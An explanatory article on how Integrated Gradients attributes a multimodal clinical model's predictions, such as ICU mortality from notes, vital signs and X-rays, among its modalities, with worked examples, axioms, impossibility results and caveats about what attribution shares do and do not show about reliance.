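# Using Integrated Gradients to check which inputs a multimodal clinical model relies on

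## What a multimodal clinical model is and how Integrated Gradients works

A multimodal clinical model is a machine-learning model that predicts something about a patient, such as death in intensive care or readmission within a month, from more than one kind of data, or modality. Clinical notes are one modality and chest X-rays another. Vital signs and laboratory values can count as two more, but some models treat them as a single modality, the structured record. Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for dividing a single prediction among its inputs. It gives each input a number, its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value. A researcher can therefore compare the total attribution of the words in the notes with that of the pixels in the X-ray. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced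 IG for neural networks in general. One of the method's first test cases was a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

### An intensive-care model with three inputs

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with all the usual parts. It uses data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient will die in intensive care. The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. For 6,677 stays, the database had all the inputs the model needs: an hourly record of vital signs, medications and other measurements; the clinical notes; and a chest X-ray.

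The hourly record is a table with a row for every hour, the notes are prose, and the X-ray is a grid of pixels, so each gets its own encoder, a neural network that turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers (an embedding). The hourly record goes to BEHRT, which is designed for health records and is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence by weighing each element against the others. The notes go to BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on biomedical and clinical text. Hooman and colleagues join the notes in order of time, cut them into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), encode each chunk and average the results. The X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, goes to ResNet-34, an image-recognition network. A last step converts each of the three outputs to a list of 256 numbers.

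The model then has to combine the lists. Fusion refers to when and how it does this, and there are three kinds.

Early fusion joins the inputs themselves. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026) does this for some of its models of readmission to intensive care. It combines summary statistics of the vital signs, patient details, diagnosis codes and a numerical version of the notes into one row per patient, then trains decision trees on the rows. Intermediate fusion joins the encoded representations, and later layers of the same network process the result. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and then combines the predictions, for instance by averaging them. Hooman and colleagues' model uses intermediate fusion. It forms ten combinations of the encoded modalities (each alone, each ordered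 pair, and all three together) and learns how much weight to give each combination for each patient.

Papers use different labels for the same kind of fusion. Hooman and colleagues use "deep" or "joint" fusion for what *A systematic review of multimodal machine learning models for heart failure classification* (2026) calls "middle fusion". Zhang and colleagues call one of their networks "late fusion", but it joins encoded vectors and passes them through two further layers, which makes it intermediate fusion by the definition above. It is safer to classify a model by what it joins than by its paper's label, because the type of fusion affects attribution. If a model averages three separate predictions, each modality's contribution is its term in the average. If later layers mix the modalities, the contributions are no longer separate terms, and an attribution method is needed to work them out.

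The network's last layer produces a raw score called the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula turns a logit z into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 gives a risk of 50%, a logit of −2 gives 12%, and a logit of 4 gives 98%. Some networks produce two raw scores, one for death and one for survival, and the death score minus the survival score then serves as the logit.

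The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For death in intensive care, the model of Hooman and colleagues reached 0.80. A late-fusion model with the same encoders and training data reached 0.72, and one that only averaged the embeddings reached 0.70.

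### What the AUROC leaves open

An AUROC is calculated only from the final scores and the outcomes, so even a high one does not show whether the X-ray affected the scores. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*. They trained one version of an intensive-care model on the structured record alone, which consisted of measurements and laboratory values from the first six hours, plus age and sex. Other versions also used measurements from an electrocardiogram (ECG), radiology reports, or both. On 9,806 patients kept out of training, the AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.8969 both for the version with the structured record alone and for the version with everything. All five versions fell between 0.8964 and 0.8972. Only about a fifth of the stays had a radiology report in time, but even among those patients the reports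 made no measurable difference.

It is impossible to tell from the number 0.8969 alone which of the two models produced it, or whether the reports affected any patient's score. The same doubt applies to the three-input model. When Hooman and colleagues masked the notes and the X-ray, they still measured an AUROC of 0.76, so the hourly record was enough for most of the model's ability to rank patients.

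Training on several modalities at once can also leave a model weak at using one of them. In *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* (2026), models that classify chest X-rays with the help of text performed substantially better on the image alone if their training had deliberately balanced the two modalities. A hospital that buys a model to interpret scans would want to know whether it was trained this way.

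Knowing which modality drove a prediction also helps at the bedside. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) include, among the things a development team should have ready before clinical evaluation starts, an account for each patient of which modality dominated the prediction and by how much. A clinician can then ask which phrases mattered if it was the notes, or which measurements and hours mattered if it was the vital signs. A heatmap over the X-ray cannot replace this account because, as *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) points out, an image heatmap alone does not show whether the prediction came from the anatomy, a diagnostic phrase in the text or the structured data.

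### The formula

Let F be the number to explain, for example the logit for death. Let x be the patient's actual data, a long list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. Let x′ be the baseline, a reference input of the same shape that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for pictures and zeros for text; what to use for a clinical record is a question of its own. The attribution of input number i is

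IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the formula, x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline to the patient's data. At α = 0 it is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the patient's data, and at α = 0.3 every input has moved 30% of the way. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is how fast the output rises at that point as input i increases slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Because α runs from 0 to 1, the integral equals the average gradient along the line. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is how far input i moves from the baseline to the patient's value. The attribution is this distance times the average gradient, just as the height a road gains is its horizontal length times its average slope. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points along the line.

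Where a function levels off, the gradient at the patient's own data can miss an input's contribution, although it is simpler to compute than IG. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so an attribution based only on that gradient would be 0, even though x raised the output to 1. IG starts at the baseline, x = 0. The average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole rise. The gradient has the same problem with a risk score that climbs with a laboratory value and then levels off.

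### An example by hand

Take a model with only two inputs, notes n and vital signs v. Each is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, and the output is

F(n, v) = n + v + 2nv

The notes alone raise the output by 1, and so do the vital signs alone. The last term is an interaction that adds 2 only when both are present. The four possible outputs are F(0,0) = 0, F(1,0) = 1, F(0,1) = 1 and F(1,1) = 4. If F is a logit, the predicted risk is 50% with neither input, 73% with one and 98% with both.

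For the attribution of the notes, the first step is the gradient with respect to n, which is 1 + 2v. On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) both inputs equal α, so the gradient there is 1 + 2α. It starts at 1, ends at 3 and rises evenly in between, which makes its average 2. The integral agrees:

∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = 1 + 1 = 2

The notes input changed by 1, so its attribution is 1 × 2 = 2. The vital signs enter the function in the same way, with gradient 1 + 2n, so their attribution is also 2. The two attributions sum to 4, which equals F(1,1) − F(0,0).

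Each attribution of 2 is the sum of 1 from the input's own term and 1 from its half of the interaction term. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calculate the attributions for the product x₁x₂ alone, with the same baseline and input, and get one half for each factor. Here the product is multiplied by 2, so each factor gets 1.

The split is even because the two inputs move together along the straight line. If the notes moved from 0 to 1 before the vital signs moved at all, v would be 0 and the gradient would be 1 while the notes moved, so the notes would get 1. Then, while the vital signs moved, n would be 1 and the gradient would be 3, so the vital signs would get 3. The opposite order would give the notes 3 and the vital signs 1. The total is still 4 in either order, but the input that moves last gets the whole interaction.

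### The axioms and an older cost-sharing rule

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the formula from axioms, which are requirements that any attribution method should meet. They had first looked for an experimental test, but found none that could distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model.

The axiom that matters most for adding things up is completeness: the attributions of all inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof is short. When α grows by a tiny amount, every input moves a little, and the output changes by the sum, over all inputs, of gradient times movement. Adding up these tiny changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output. Adding them up separately for each input gives the attributions. The two sums contain the same terms. The other main axioms are these:

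- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule on the plateau.
- Dummy, which the 2017 paper calls sensitivity(b): an input on which the function does not depend at all gets exactly zero. If the layers after the image encoder multiplied its result by zero, every pixel of the X-ray would have an attribution of 0.
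- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. This covers late fusion by averaging logits.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal attributions, as n and v did above.

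The original paper also argued that IG is the only method that preserves symmetry among those that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input. Other researchers later found counterexamples to parts of this uniqueness argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired it by adding conditions. One of their versions considers only paths on which no input reverses direction, and also requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Under those conditions, IG is again the only method that qualifies. The counterexamples did not affect completeness, and the repair does not change the IG formula.

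The IG formula comes from game theory and is several decades older than its use on neural networks. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974, and economists know it as the Aumann-Shapley rule for sharing costs. Suppose that several hospital departments share a laboratory whose running cost depends in a complicated way on how many tests each department orders. To divide the cost, the rule treats all the orders as growing in proportion from zero to their actual level. Each department then pays for its tests at the average marginal cost along the way. Replacing the cost with the model's output, the orders with the inputs and zero with the baseline gives IG. Sarpong and Commey write out the two expressions, which are identical. The rule was designed to divide the whole bill with nothing left over, and this is the same property that IG calls completeness.

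### Adding over groups of inputs

A clinical model has many thousands of inputs, and nobody wants to look at an attribution for each. Completeness makes it possible to add them up. The order of addition does not matter, so a researcher can sort the inputs into groups in any way at all and total each group. As long as every input belongs to exactly one group, the group totals still sum to the change in the output. For the three-input model,

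IG(notes) + IG(hourly record) + IG(X-ray) = F(x) − F(x′)

where each term on the left is the sum over all inputs of that modality. Suppose that the logit is −2.0 at the baseline and 1.0 for a certain patient. There are then 3.0 points to divide. The notes might get 1.8 of them, the hourly record 1.5 and the X-ray −0.3. The minus sign means that moving from the baseline image to the patient's own X-ray lowered the predicted risk, on average along the line. Dividing a modality's total by the sum over all modalities gives its modality share, which is 60% for the notes in this case. (Shares of signed totals, as here, differ from shares of absolute values.)

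Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. Its inputs describe single atoms and pairs of atoms. For one molecule, bonded pairs together contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%, which leaves 57% for the single atoms.

Researchers use the same addition at every scale. A token enters a transformer as an embedding of perhaps several hundred numbers, and IG gives each number an attribution. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes the usual way to get one score per token, which is to sum the attributions over the embedding. Adding the token scores gives a score for the note, and adding the note scores gives a score for the modality. Researchers can also sum over time. In *Continuous imputation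 of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026), a study of intensive-care patients, each variable has an attribution for each of 12 hourly steps, and the researchers first summed these to get one signed number per variable and patient. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) summed the attributions for each medical concept that its models take from clinical notes over embedding dimensions, time steps and hospital encounters.

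Clinical papers of this kind regularly use IG. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their readmission model, which takes vital signs, notes and diagnosis codes, and reported an attribution of 20.1% for a variable that measures how much shorter a stay was than the average for its unit. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* (2026) combines ECG waveforms with vital signs, and projects the attributions back onto the ECG trace so that a clinician can see which parts of the heartbeat contributed to the warning. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy* (2026) combines radiology reports with structured health records, and uses IG to rank the words in the reports by their average importance to the prediction.

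## Deciding what is meant by reliance

A study may report that the clinical notes received 60% of the attribution and conclude that the model relies mostly on the notes. The percentage has an exact definition, but "relies on" can mean at least four things, and a modality can score high on one and zero on another even when the calculation is correct.

### Four questions

- Split: how does the output for this patient, measured from the baseline, divide among the modalities? IG answers this question, and modality shares express the answer.
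- Output change: how far does the output for this patient move if one modality changes and the others stay as they are? Anyone who can run the model can edit the input and run it again.
- Performance loss: how much accuracy does the trained model lose, over many patients, when one modality stops carrying information?
- Retraining loss: how much accuracy do developers lose if they leave the modality out from the start and train a new model on the rest?

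The split, the output change and the performance loss all describe one trained model. The retraining loss compares two models, and the one trained without the modality could have learned to get the same information from the remaining inputs. Hooman and colleagues measured a performance loss when they masked the notes and the X-ray. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained a separate version for each set of inputs and found a retraining loss of zero for the ECG and radiology reports together.

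Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the performance loss a formal definition, which they call model reliance:

MR = (expected error with the variable scrambled) / (expected error with the data intact)

Scrambling means giving each patient the value of another patient picked at random. Each value is still realistic by itself but is no longer related to the outcome. A model reliance (MR) of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and an MR of 1 means that the error stays the same. The "variable" can be a group of variables, so the definition also works for a whole modality. Fisher and colleagues use a separate measure, algorithm reliance, for the effect of retraining without the variable.

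The relevant measure of reliance depends on who is asking. A clinician looking at one alarming prediction may want to see how it is split among the inputs, to decide which part of the record to read first. An auditor may want to know whether a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray affects the predicted risk. The auditor can measure that output change for a given image by erasing the stamp and running the model again. A development team planning for an imaging outage needs to know the performance loss, because the hospital will be running the same model without its images.

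A hospital deciding whether to buy a new test needs to know the retraining loss, which is how much performance drops when the model is retrained without that test. If the hospital doesn't buy the test, it will use a model built without it rather than one that was trained on the test and is always missing that input.

### Three models with the same attributions

Let a and b be two modalities that are each either 0 or 1. For example, a could be 1 if the notes mention severe pneumonia, and b could be 1 if the X-ray shows it. The model adds them and caps the total at 1:

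F(a, b) = min(a + b, 1)

For a patient with a = b = 1 and a baseline of (0,0), both inputs equal α along the straight line from the baseline to the patient. Their sum is 2α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.5. The gradient with respect to a is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Since a changes by 1, its attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. By symmetry, b also gets 0.5, and the two attributions sum to F(1,1) − F(0,0) = 1, as completeness requires.

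The output is F(0,1) = 1 without the notes and F(1,0) = 1 without the X-ray. Each modality has half of the attribution, but removing either one doesn't change the output because the other is enough to reach the cap.

Two other models give the same output and the same attributions for this patient:

| Model | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Output with both | Output without a | Output change |
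|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1): either is enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2: each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a × b: both are necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who sees only the attributions cannot tell which row the model belongs to, and the test data may not help either. Suppose that the notes and the X-ray always agree, that half of the patients have a = b = 1, and that exactly those patients die. For each patient, all three models then give the same output, and each model has an AUROC of 1. Their outputs would differ only for patients whose notes and X-ray disagree, and the data contain no such patients.

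Reliance can also be measured by lost accuracy. Scrambling a in the capped model lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.75. The patients who died still have b = 1 and still get an output of 1, but half of the survivors now receive a = 1 from another patient, so their output also becomes 1. (The original error was zero, so the ratio MR is undefined here and the difference must be used instead.) Setting a to 0 for everybody would have left the AUROC at 1, so a performance loss means little unless the researcher states what replaced the original values. The retraining loss is zero, because a new model trained without a can predict the outcome from b alone.

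So for one modality in one model, it is correct to report a split of 0.5, an output change of 0, a performance loss of 0.25 under scrambling, and a retraining loss of 0.

The attribution and the output change are equal when the model is a sum of separate functions, f(a) + g(b). The attribution of a is then f(a) minus the value of f at the baseline, and replacing a with its baseline lowers the output by the same amount. Late fusion that averages logits has this form. Once later layers mix the modalities, the output change can be larger or smaller than the attribution. In the model n + v + 2nv, whose output is 4, the notes and the vital signs each have an attribution of 2, but removing either lowers the output by 3. Redundancy makes the output change smaller than the attribution, as in the capped model, where removing either input has no effect.

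The models F = a and F = b would also predict perfectly on the pneumonia data. Scrambling a lowers the first model's AUROC to 0.5 and leaves the second's at 1. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models that perform about equally well, a range they call model class reliance. A wide range means a model can perform well on the data whether it uses the variable heavily or ignores it. They could calculate the range for some simpler kinds of model, but left neural networks as an open problem.

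### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that it is not safe in general to infer from an attribution how a prediction would change if the input changed. Readers often make this inference when they assume that raising a laboratory value with a large positive attribution would raise the predicted risk, or that a value with zero attribution does not matter.

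The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. IG has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the other inputs.

The first assumption is that the input can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, as an all-zero baseline usually does. The second is that, for any behaviour the user wants to test for near the patient, some model of the kind being used behaves that way there and continues as a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

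The main step of the proof uses a single laboratory value x, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1. The user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as x goes from 0.8 to 1.2.

- Model A is F(x) = x. The output rises throughout.
- Model B climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with slope −1, so it is back at 1 when x = 1.
- Model C starts at 1, sinks to 0.8 at x = 0.8 and then rises with slope 1, so it too equals 1 when x = 1.

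With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal F(1) − F(0). Models A and B therefore both get 1, although near this patient a higher laboratory value raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Model C gets 0, although it is identical to A near this patient. Adding separate functions of other inputs to the model does not change the attribution of x, because Integrated Gradients is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, its slopes outside can be adjusted to produce any attribution. They also prove a version for groups of inputs, so adding up the attributions of a modality does not avoid the problem.

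They state the conclusion in terms that doctors use for diagnostic tests. If a rule uses only the attributions to decide, for instance, whether the output rises or falls, its worst-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity over the models allowed cannot sum to more than 1. A coin toss already achieves that sum. A rule that guarantees 90% sensitivity can therefore guarantee at most 10% specificity.

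The theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG does. Sarpong and Commey summarise it inaccurately as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether the networks people train in practice are as awkward as Models B and C.

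Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of small images, none of them clinical. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increases or decreases gave the higher output, and whether the output changed much. Predictions of these results based on IG or SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. For IG, a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

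Attributions still reveal the behaviour of a linear model. For other models, the gradient at the patient's own data correctly predicts the effect of a very small change in one input. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times on altered inputs. One of the paper's examples tests whether a watermark covering 10 pixels affects the output, assuming that the output cannot change faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in those pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method cannot cover every possible change to an X-ray. However, testing what happens when one specified image replaces the patient's X-ray takes only one extra run per patient.

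### Replies and later results

One could reply that real models are smoother than the ones in the proof. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out how much smoothness is needed for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some way the model might behave on a sample of other cases that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. A gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, even with a limit on how steep it can be. It becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

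They note that many of their results on gradients extend to other methods built from the raw gradient. This holds for IG because it uses the model's gradients only along the line from the baseline to the patient. With two or more inputs that vary continuously, a random sample of other patients will almost certainly include none on that line. A differentiable model could therefore give any predictions for those patients without changing its attributions for this one.

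Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative about a very flexible class of models, then any finite number of them is also uninformative. This matters for importance profiles, which average attributions over a test set. The result covers tabular data and concerns what a user can conclude with certainty, so it does not exclude probable conclusions. Günther and colleagues still consider such explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, but they object to high-risk uses, where people expect an explanation to be reliable.

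A small average is no safer to interpret than a large one. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point where there are data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on values that never occur together, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out the feature's effect. They also proved that a small average does justify discarding a feature if the SHAP values are calculated on rows made by shuffling every column of the data independently. Their proof is for SHAP, so it does not show that the same shuffle would justify discarding a feature with a small IG share.

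*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds directly to Bilodeau and colleagues by proving that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions when the features are correlated. It also gives a positive result for attribution to groups of features. The capped model shows why groups can help. If the notes and the X-ray count as one group, the group has an attribution of 1, and removing it lowers the output by 1. Grouping by modality does not help here because the redundancy is between the modalities.

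Correlation also limits how well any method can rank features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking here is one that always orders the features, which is unrelated to IG's completeness. In the pneumonia data, F = a and F = b are equally good models, and a faithful ranking puts a first for F = a and b first for F = b. A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them or leave a and b unordered.

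### PiCME: the smallest share and the largest gain

Golovanevsky, Mahableshwarkar and colleagues (2025), in *PiCME*, trained models on five modalities from MIMIC-IV and its companion collection of chest X-rays: discharge summaries, radiology reports, chest X-rays, demographics, and time series of vital signs and laboratory results. One task was to predict whether patients in intensive care would die in hospital. The researchers compared three kinds of model and averaged each result over 10 training runs with different random starting points.

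The contrastive model learns in two stages. The first trains the encoders without using the outcome, by pulling together the embeddings of one patient's modalities and pushing apart those of different patients. The researchers then freeze the encoders, join the embeddings end to end and train only a small classifier to predict death. The fully supervised comparison model has the same kinds of encoder and classifier, but all its parts learn from the outcome. All parts of the modality-gated model also learn from the outcome, but the model scales each modality by a weight taken from the contrastive stage.

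For mortality, IG gave discharge summaries a share of 0.264, radiology reports 0.249, demographics 0.237, X-rays 0.184 and time series 0.066. For three of these modalities, the gain from adding the modality to the other four can also be calculated from the published results. The gains below are in AUROC points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Modality added last | IG share | Contrastive model | Fully supervised model | Modality-gated model |
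|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.237 | −1.74 | +2.17 | +3.20 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.184 | −3.01 | +0.17 | +3.23 |
| Time series | 0.066 | −1.54 | +6.27 | +14.11 |

Time series have the smallest share but produce by far the largest gain in both models that learned entirely from the outcome. In the fully supervised model, they raised the AUROC from 66.92 to 73.19. Each figure is an average of 10 training runs, and the spread between runs was about 3 points, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the increase. In the contrastive model, the AUROC fell from 62.98 to 61.44, which is less than the spread between runs.

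So it matters which model the shares describe. Golovanevsky and colleagues most likely applied IG to the classifier on top of the frozen encoders. They ran it on the joined embeddings that the classifier takes as input, and at that point they refer to the part of their overview diagram that shows the contrastive model. Their wording leaves some doubt because they place the analysis in a "supervised context", which might mean the fully supervised model. However, the classifier also learns from the outcome, which would explain the word "supervised".

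If that is right, the results are consistent. The contrastive model made little use of the time series and gained nothing from them. The gain of 6.27 points came from a different model, whose encoder had learned from the outcome which information to keep from the vital signs. IG on the embeddings can only assign credit to information that the encoders pass on. The contrastive stage favours information that helps match a patient's modalities with one another, and a drop in blood pressure that no report mentions may not help with matching even if it is a sign of danger. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that time series were the hardest modality to align with the others, and they suggest that a more specialised encoder might do better.

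Even if IG was run on the fully supervised model, the two results do not contradict each other. The 0.066 would be a share of attribution and the 6.27 points would be the performance lost on retraining, and the capped model shows that these two measures can differ.

The attribution shares also rank the five modalities in the same order as the weights from the contrastive stage, where time series again came last, with 0.100 against 0.297 for discharge summaries. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this agreement as validation of the weights. It is evidence about how one model uses its embeddings, but poor evidence about which data are worth collecting. A hospital that dropped the time series because of it would have lost the largest gain in the table. A large share also does not imply that a modality improves the predictions, because shares sum to 1 by construction, even in a model that gains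 nothing from its inputs. Demographics had 24% of the attribution, yet the contrastive model did no better with them than without.

Even the retraining loss for a modality depends on which other modalities the model uses and on the task. Adding X-rays to discharge summaries and demographics raised the contrastive model's AUROC from 64.29 to 75.94, but adding them after the other four modalities lowered it by 3 points. When the fully supervised model had to identify which of 25 conditions a patient had, time series raised its AUROC only from 73.13 to 73.43. To find out what time series would add to a mortality prediction made at 48 hours, a hospital should therefore compare models trained without discharge summaries, which have not been written by then.

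## Choosing the output, the layer and the number of steps

Before running IG, a researcher must choose which model output to explain, which layer to compute attributions for, and how many steps to use to approximate the integral. Papers often cover these choices in one line of the methods section, but any of them can change the share of attribution each modality receives.

### The output

A mortality model can output a logit or a probability. If the logit is linear in the inputs, each input gets the same share of the total attribution with either output. The gradient of the probability p with respect to an input is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, and in a linear model the gradient of the logit is a constant weight. The factor p(1 − p) changes along the line from the baseline to the patient, but at each point it is the same for every input, so it cancels out of the shares.

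It no longer cancels when the logit's own gradients change along the line. Take the logit

z = −4 + 4a + 4b²

and let a and b both go from 0 to 1. The logit rises from −4 to 4, and the risk from 1.8% to 98.2%. Each input adds 4 to the logit, so the logit splits 50/50. For the probability, the factor p(1 − p) is largest where the risk is 50%, about 62% of the way along the line. The logit's gradient there is 4 for a and 4.9 for b, so b gets more of the rise. The attributions are 0.45 and 0.51, or about 47% and 53%.

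The choice between logit and probability matters more when a study averages attributions over patients. *RiVaT-Fuse* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) describes a model that grades diabetic eye disease from a retinal photograph and 16 items of patient information, such as age and insulin use. For one healthy patient, going from a blurred copy of the photograph to the real one lowered the logit for "needs referral" by 5.3, from −7.1 to −12.4, and the probability from 0.08% to 0.0004%. This patient would strongly affect an average of logit attributions but barely affect an average of probability attributions. The logit is better for studying how a network computes its score, but the probability is closer to what clinicians act on, since nobody would treat those two risks differently.

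Suppose a network has separate scores for death and survival, and the notes raise both by 2 while the vital signs raise only the death score, by 1. Explaining the death score alone gives the notes 67% of the attribution. But the notes had no effect on the predicted risk, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Explaining the difference between the two scores, called the class contrast, correctly gives the notes 0 and the vital signs 1. *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explained this kind of difference for a model that detects heart conditions from an ECG.

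A model with more than two classes has more outputs to choose from. Xu and colleagues' model gives a probability for each of five disease grades, from 0 to 4. They explained the expected grade, which is the sum of each grade times its probability. A feature that moves probability from grade 2 to grade 4 raises the expected grade but lowers the probability of grade 2, so its attribution can be positive for the expected grade and negative for the grade 2 probability. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against pooling rankings from different outputs.

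Survival models predict when an event will happen, so choosing an output also means choosing a date. In the standard Cox model, the death rate at any time is a common rate multiplied by e^η, where η is the patient's risk score. The risk of death by any date rises with η, so if η is linear in the inputs, each input's share of the attribution is the same for every date. Other survival networks let effects change over time, so the shares can depend on the date. Suppose a patient's cumulative hazard (the death rate added up over time) is v at 30 days and v + 3d at one year, where v represents the vital signs and d the diagnoses. If both go from 0 to 1, the vital signs receive 100% of the attribution at 30 days and 25% at one year.

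### An ensemble whose shares follow from its weights

The arithmetic is simplest in late fusion. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. One branch, a recurrent network that reads the vital signs hour by hour, produces a probability. A language model produces another from the notes. The researchers convert both probabilities to logits and standardise them, so that 0 is the average for the validation patients and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A logistic regression then combines the two:

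logit(p) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Here z₁ is the standardised logit from the vital signs, z₂ is the one from the notes, and b, w₁ and w₂ are learned constants. The vital signs contribute w₁z₁ and the notes contribute w₂z₂. Each one's share is the absolute value of its contribution divided by the sum of the two absolute values. With made-up weights of w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.8, a patient with z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −0.5 has contributions of 1.5 and −0.4, and shares of 79% and 21%.

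Applying IG to this formula with the baseline z₁ = z₂ = 0 gives the same contributions, and it needs no numerical integration because the gradients are constant. This baseline represents a patient for whom both branches give their average output. A branch therefore gets a small share when its output is close to average, even if it used a lot of information to produce that output.

Across 2,448 test patients, the median share was about 37% for the notes and 63% for the vital signs. But the notes branch alone predicted death slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.855 for the vital signs branch.

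The shares also don't show which hours or phrases produced each branch's output. Bakumenko and colleagues ran IG separately inside each branch to find this out, but those attributions can't be combined directly with the shares. They explain the branch's probability, whereas the logistic regression uses its logit. They also have a different baseline, because IG in the vital-signs branch starts from an all-zero record, while the shares are measured from the branch's average output, and the two need not match. If the standardised logit for the all-zero record were −0.5, IG attributions of that logit to the hours and variables of the patient above would sum to 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0, while the vital signs' contribution in the logistic regression is 1.5. Running IG from the final logit back to the inputs of both branches would give consistent attributions, but their totals for each modality could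 differ from the published shares.

### The layer

IG needs inputs that can change gradually from a baseline to the patient's value, as a heart rate or a pixel can. A model stores each word as an entry number in a vocabulary, and there is no meaningful word halfway between two entries, so for text IG starts at the token embeddings. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied it this way to the words of the reports in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* used the embeddings of codes in health records. In that model, the embedding of a laboratory result is the sum of one embedding for the test and another for the range its value falls in. The researchers ran IG on the sum, so a single score covers both the fact that someone ordered the test and its result.

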